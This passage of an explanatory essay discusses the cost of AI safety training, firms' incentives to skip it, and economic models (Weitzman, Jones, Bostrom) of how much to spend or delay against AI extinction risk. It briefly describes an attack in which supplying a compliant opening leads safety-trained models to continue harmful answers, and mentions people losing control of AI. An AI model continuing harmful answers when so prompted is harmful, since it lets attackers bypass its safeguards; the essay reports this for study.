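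Not every test showed this pattern. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, more capable models did worse because they knew more. An improvement that correlates strongly with ability can still be real, since a model that gives fewer false answers about medicine is safer whatever the reason. But that improvement involved no alignment tax, so it can't be used to estimate the tax from deliberate safety work. Askell and colleagues had acknowledged that they made little effort to separate alignment from ability in their own safety questions, and that larger models did somewhat better on them even without the conversations.

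Later studies avoid this problem by counting answers to harmful requests. Huang and colleagues found that harmful answers more than tripled as the model learned to reason, so a higher count did not reflect incompetence. But a lower count can. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer the question about the Spanish swear word but no longer found the right one. A model can score as safer because it has become worse at giving harmful answers, in which case the gain in safety is also the loss of ability.

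Safety training sometimes makes a model less capable without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues applied SafeChain to a third model, LIMO, its accuracy on the science test fell by 8 points, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. In the comparison by Niu and colleagues, SafeRLHF lowered the model's score in harder mathematics by 30 points and made it more than twice as likely to comply with the requests in HarmBench, though slightly safer on SORRY-Bench. A developer could present the same training as a success or a failure by choosing which benchmark to report, and a safety score chosen that way amounts to symbolic compliance.

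Even a real gain in safety may be shallow. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. When an attacker supplied a compliant opening, models that would normally refuse often continued the answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared four common training methods and found that none was best at everything. Two led on factual accuracy, and a different pair led on safety. A single figure for alignment, or for its cost, would hide such differences.

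### A reason to skip safety, or an excuse

Leike worried that companies in a very competitive market cannot afford a large alignment tax. Suppose two companies split a $10-billion-a-year market equally, and safety work would cost each $300 million. If only one does the work, its model is slightly worse and it loses $1 billion in sales to the other.

| | Company A earns | Company B earns |
|---|---|---|
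| Both do the safety work | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Only A does it | $3.7 billion | $6 billion |
| Neither does it | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Each company earns $1.3 billion more by skipping the work, whatever its rival does. If each unsafe model causes $2 billion of harm to outsiders, the work is worth far more than it costs, but neither company will do it. People inside a company may also see the drawbacks of the work more clearly than its benefits. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* points out that, before a release, the danger of losing to a faster rival is more vivid than an accident that may never happen. Reason saw the same bias in managers who had to choose between production and protection.

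According to EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguished two responses. One is to get developers to pay the tax, through persuasion or an agreement that binds them all. In the example, a law that applied to both companies would cost each only $300 million, because neither would lose sales to the other. The other response is to reduce the tax through research. A training method that left the model as capable as before would also prevent the loss of sales, cutting the gain from skipping safety from $1.3 billion to $300 million.

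Neither response fully addresses delay. *brainstorm of things that could force an ai team to burn* argues that a careful group would need a lead of more than a year over its rivals to have time to align a very powerful system. That may be true, but the argument also gives every company that considers itself careful a reason to hurry now, and a company in a hurry is likely to do less safety work.

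Companies may also use complaints about the tax to avoid work they never wanted to do. Documented cases are hard to find because companies seldom publish their reasons for leaving out a safeguard. But a company could cite the 31 points of accuracy lost with DirectRefusal, which is a real result, without mentioning that the training took ten minutes or that gentler methods reduced accuracy by only a small fraction as much. Outsiders usually cannot check such claims because they have no access to the model as it was before safety training.

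Both readings can be true of the same company. The race is a real pressure when even the adequate method with the lowest alignment tax has a high one, as may be the case for delay and for subjects such as virology. It is a much weaker excuse for refusal training in general, where the best published methods now impose very little tax on small models. Cohen overstated the cost of nuclear regulation by including waste that the builders could have avoided, and a developer overstates the alignment tax in the same way if it measures the tax with a crude method when a better one is available.

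## Existential risk from AI: how much protection is worth its cost

Most of the alignment tax comes from protecting against limited harms, such as giving a false answer or helping a poisoner. Some AI researchers also fear that future systems could kill everyone, either because somebody uses them to make a weapon or because people lose control of them. Philosophers call a threat of human extinction, or of some equally permanent disaster, an existential risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of this risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

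The case for unlimited protection is strongest when the risk is extinction. The Dutch rebuilt after the flood of 1953, and a government can put new capital into a failed bank, but nobody could rebuild after extinction, which would also prevent all future lives. If that loss is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite saving, and no safety margin against it could be excessive.

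### A rule for risks of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) turned this reasoning into a rule in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Under their rule, if people suspect that an action could severely harm public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it until scientists are nearly certain it is safe. The burden of proof falls on those who want to act.

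The rule rests partly on how small risks add up. Suppose a civilization keeps adopting technologies that each carry a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. It has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred of them and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five hundred, even though each gamble looks reasonable by itself. Taleb and colleagues conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply to such choices, and that even a large and likely benefit cannot outweigh a small chance of ruin. They confine the rule to risks of ruin so that it does not prevent action in other cases.

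The arithmetic depends on each new technology carrying the same risk, though. If each were half as dangerous as the last, starting at 1 per cent, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent. So the argument is strong against repeated gambles but weaker against a single one, and most economists model the arrival of very powerful AI as a single gamble.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) reached a similar conclusion without assuming an infinite loss from the start. Its "dismal theorem" combines two fairly ordinary ideas.

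Money matters more to people who have less of it. On a common assumption, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose income has halved, and sixteen times as much if it has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

Nobody knows exactly how bad things could get. If outcomes follow a bell curve of known width, extreme ones are extremely rare. But people have to estimate the width from limited data, and allowing for the chance that it is larger than it looks makes extreme outcomes much more likely. Statisticians say that the resulting distribution has a fat tail. More data makes the tail thinner but never thin enough, because disasters are rare and hardly appear in the data.

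Suppose that the chance of income halving *n* times falls in proportion to 1/*n*⁴. Going from ten halvings to twenty makes the disaster 16 times less likely but makes an extra dollar about a million times more valuable. As disasters get worse, the value of an extra dollar grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the expected value of one guaranteed dollar in that uncertain future is infinite, and people today should give up almost anything to provide it.

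Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He removed it by setting a floor below which people die, and by giving a finite value to avoiding that. With this floor, the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a catastrophe is

*qλ*/(1 + *qλ*)

where *q* is the chance of the catastrophe and *λ* is the value of survival as a multiple of present consumption. A *λ* of 100 is roughly in line with the usual value of a statistical life. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent, people should then give up a third of their consumption. But Weitzman thought that civilization as a whole might be worth far more than the people in it. With a *λ* of 1,000 the share is 83 per cent, and with 10,000 it is 98 per cent. The answer is always less than everything, but it depends on a number that nobody knows.

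Martin Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so possible disasters comparable to the worst climate change, though climate change worried him more. He was much less worried about genetically modified crops, because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes. Taleb and colleagues later made those crops the main application of their precautionary principle. People who favour extreme caution about ruin can disagree about which technologies threaten it.

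### Replies to the theorem and the rule

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs two strong assumptions, one of which is that the harm of losing income grows without limit as income approaches zero. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of impact. No society behaves like this, and people accept tiny risks of death every day.

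The theorem also requires a very fat tail. Nordhaus checked this against economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1 per cent of the ten-year periods he examined, but even larger falls were rare enough to keep the sum finite. On his estimates, people would have to be about twice as averse to risk as economists usually assume for the sum to become infinite.

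His first objection is the better one. We can learn little about extinction from past national collapses, because every country in the data belonged to a world that carried on and could send help. Weitzman also answered both objections well by pointing out that any limit on the loss makes the result finite but dependent on that limit. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details. His argument remains useful as a warning that analysts should estimate the worst cases instead of treating a small, uncertain chance as zero.

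The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different problem in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry their own risks, so a rule that forbids every serious risk also forbids the precautions and leaves no permissible option. Japan's long shutdown of its reactors, for example, removed the danger of an accident while they were running but left people in colder homes. A participant in a discussion hosted by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) similarly doubted that genetically modified crops could have infinite harms but not infinite benefits.

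Taleb and colleagues largely avoid Sunstein's objection when a precaution causes only limited harm, such as cold homes, but not when the precaution might itself lead to ruin. Very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, but it could also help prevent one, such as an engineered pandemic. If both catastrophes are treated as infinitely bad, their severity gives no basis for choosing. The sensible course is then to compare their probabilities, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Sunstein still supported some special treatment of disasters, and proposed a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" that takes cost into account.

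Unlimited protection is also hard to defend to voters. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider the argument that extinction is especially bad because it would prevent all future lives. Acting on this argument would require people alive today to accept extreme sacrifices, which a democratic government cannot demand. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

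### What the risk is worth in dollars

Jones makes this kind of calculation, counting only people alive today. American agencies value a statistical life at $10 million or more. Removing a 1 per cent chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, that comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of GDP. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent.

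The $100,000 is the break-even amount only if the money removes the whole risk. If it removes a tenth, people should pay at most $10,000. A small programme costing $100 per American, or about $34 billion, is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by only 1 in 100,000.

To find the best amount, Jones needs to know how quickly spending reduces the risk. He assumes that the danger comes once, in ten years, and that without any spending there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. Money can remove at most half of this risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left. If *G* is the total spent, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

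0.5% + 0.5% × (½)*ᴳ*

With these numbers, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the basic case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
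| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend is highest when spending reduces risk moderately well. If it hardly works, the money is wasted, and if it works very well, a smaller amount is enough. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random assumptions, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 per cent. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations.

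However, these percentages fail Jones's initial test. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. This would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, so only a tenth of the true cost is counted.

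When the units match and nothing else changes, the best amount to spend in the basic case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4 per cent. The best amount is 8.3 per cent of GDP at a risk of 5 per cent, and 15.8 per cent at a risk of 10 per cent. So the case for spending on a huge scale holds if the typical researcher in the survey is right about the danger, but not at the 1 per cent risk that Jones presents as cautious.

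The result depends just as much on how well spending works. Jones assumed, without evidence from any actual programme, that spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove half of the removable risk. If it would remove 99 per cent, spending about 2 per cent of GDP a year would be worthwhile even at an initial risk of 1 per cent. The first few billion dollars would probably do more good per dollar than the model assumes, because people usually fund the most promising work first. An optimal spending level of zero in the model is therefore a poor argument against modest programmes.

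### When waiting costs lives

Protection can also require waiting, which can itself cause harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long people should delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Waiting might make the operation safer, but some patients will die before they receive it, just as some die while a regulator reviews an effective drug.

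Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. He counts only the interests of people who already exist. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch with a risk *x* of killing everyone would lengthen the average life as long as

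(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on the hoped-for cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People could also launch AI later, when it is safer. Suppose a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and safety research reduces that risk by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, while 2.5 per cent of people die of other causes, so waiting is clearly worth it. After 9.4 years, the risk is just under 19 per cent. Another year would lower it by about 2 points, but about 2 per cent of people would die who would otherwise have survived the launch. The benefit of waiting longer no longer exceeds the harm, so launching then is optimal in the model, despite the remaining risk of killing everyone.

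The table shows the best delay for other starting points.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays, like Jones's spending, make most sense when safety work is moderately effective. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have built a system that could become superintelligent, because researchers can then study that system directly. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full release.

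Small changes in what people value can reverse whether it is better to launch superintelligence at once or wait. In the basic model, with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch at once. If people discount future years by 3 per cent, it is best to wait 29 years. If they discount at that rate but also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, it is again best to launch at once.

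The model also overstates how many people would die while waiting. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. But the model spreads deaths evenly over time, so 2.5 per cent of people die in the first year, about three times too many. If the example above used 0.8 per cent, people should wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, until the risk falls to about 6 per cent. This correction goes slightly too far, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged.

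### How much future people count

The most serious objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who has not yet been born. Future people lose little if superintelligence arrives a few decades late, but if humanity goes extinct, they will never live. Bostrom told a critic that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that it is his overall view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

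Counting future people would lengthen the best delay a great deal, but not without limit. In the example with a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 50 if future people count for a hundred times as much as everyone alive today. Making them count ten times more adds only about 22 years, much as ten times the wealth behind a dike justified a fixed increase in its height. These figures assume that safety research keeps reducing the risk at the same rate and that no other disaster kills everyone in the meantime. If research stalled while the risk was still high, the right decision could be never to launch.

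People alive today also have different interests. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, since they may not live to see a later one, while healthy young people can wait. Superintelligence also may not be the only way to get the benefits. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's earlier model of how much existential risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. Allowing for a pause and for growth from other sources weakened the case for accepting a high risk. Bostrom likewise finds that a cure for ageing developed without superintelligence would justify much longer delays.

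Bostrom warns that a real pause in AI development might go worse than the ideal one in his model. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or push development towards military projects and less careful developers. It could also produce "safety theater", paperwork that adds cost without reducing the danger. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. They are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that pausing is a mistake.

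### Limits on the pace of AI

Both models can justify a very large safety margin. A few per cent of GDP would be far more than any country spends on AI safety, and a delay of ten or twenty years would be very long for an industry that releases new models every few months. But neither model supports unlimited protection, because each has a point beyond which more spending or delay does more harm than good. Nobody knows where that point is, because the survey only gives researchers' opinions of the risk, and nobody has measured how much a billion dollars or a year of safety research would reduce it.

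One option is to let the length of a delay depend on test results. In another version of his model, Bostrom lets developers test a system repeatedly, launching early if it passes and waiting longer if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortened the pause by two years. Testing left people better off in all eight scenarios, but usually only slightly, because he assumed crude tests that could expose a terrible system but could rarely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

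In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both discussing how to pace the development of the most capable AI systems. Companies could, for example, agree on a limit to how capable their systems may become and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They would need a common measure of capability. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is one candidate, but it misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to manipulate.

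A limit on safety delays would sensibly tie each delay to a condition instead of a fixed number of years. Even a perfect measure of ability would not be enough to judge how dangerous a model is, since the safeguards on two equally capable models can differ greatly in how well they work. AI companies would still have to agree on what counts as an adequate safeguard. If they set that standard too low, the limit would offer little protection, but too high a standard could hold back a useful system for years to remove a risk that was already very small.
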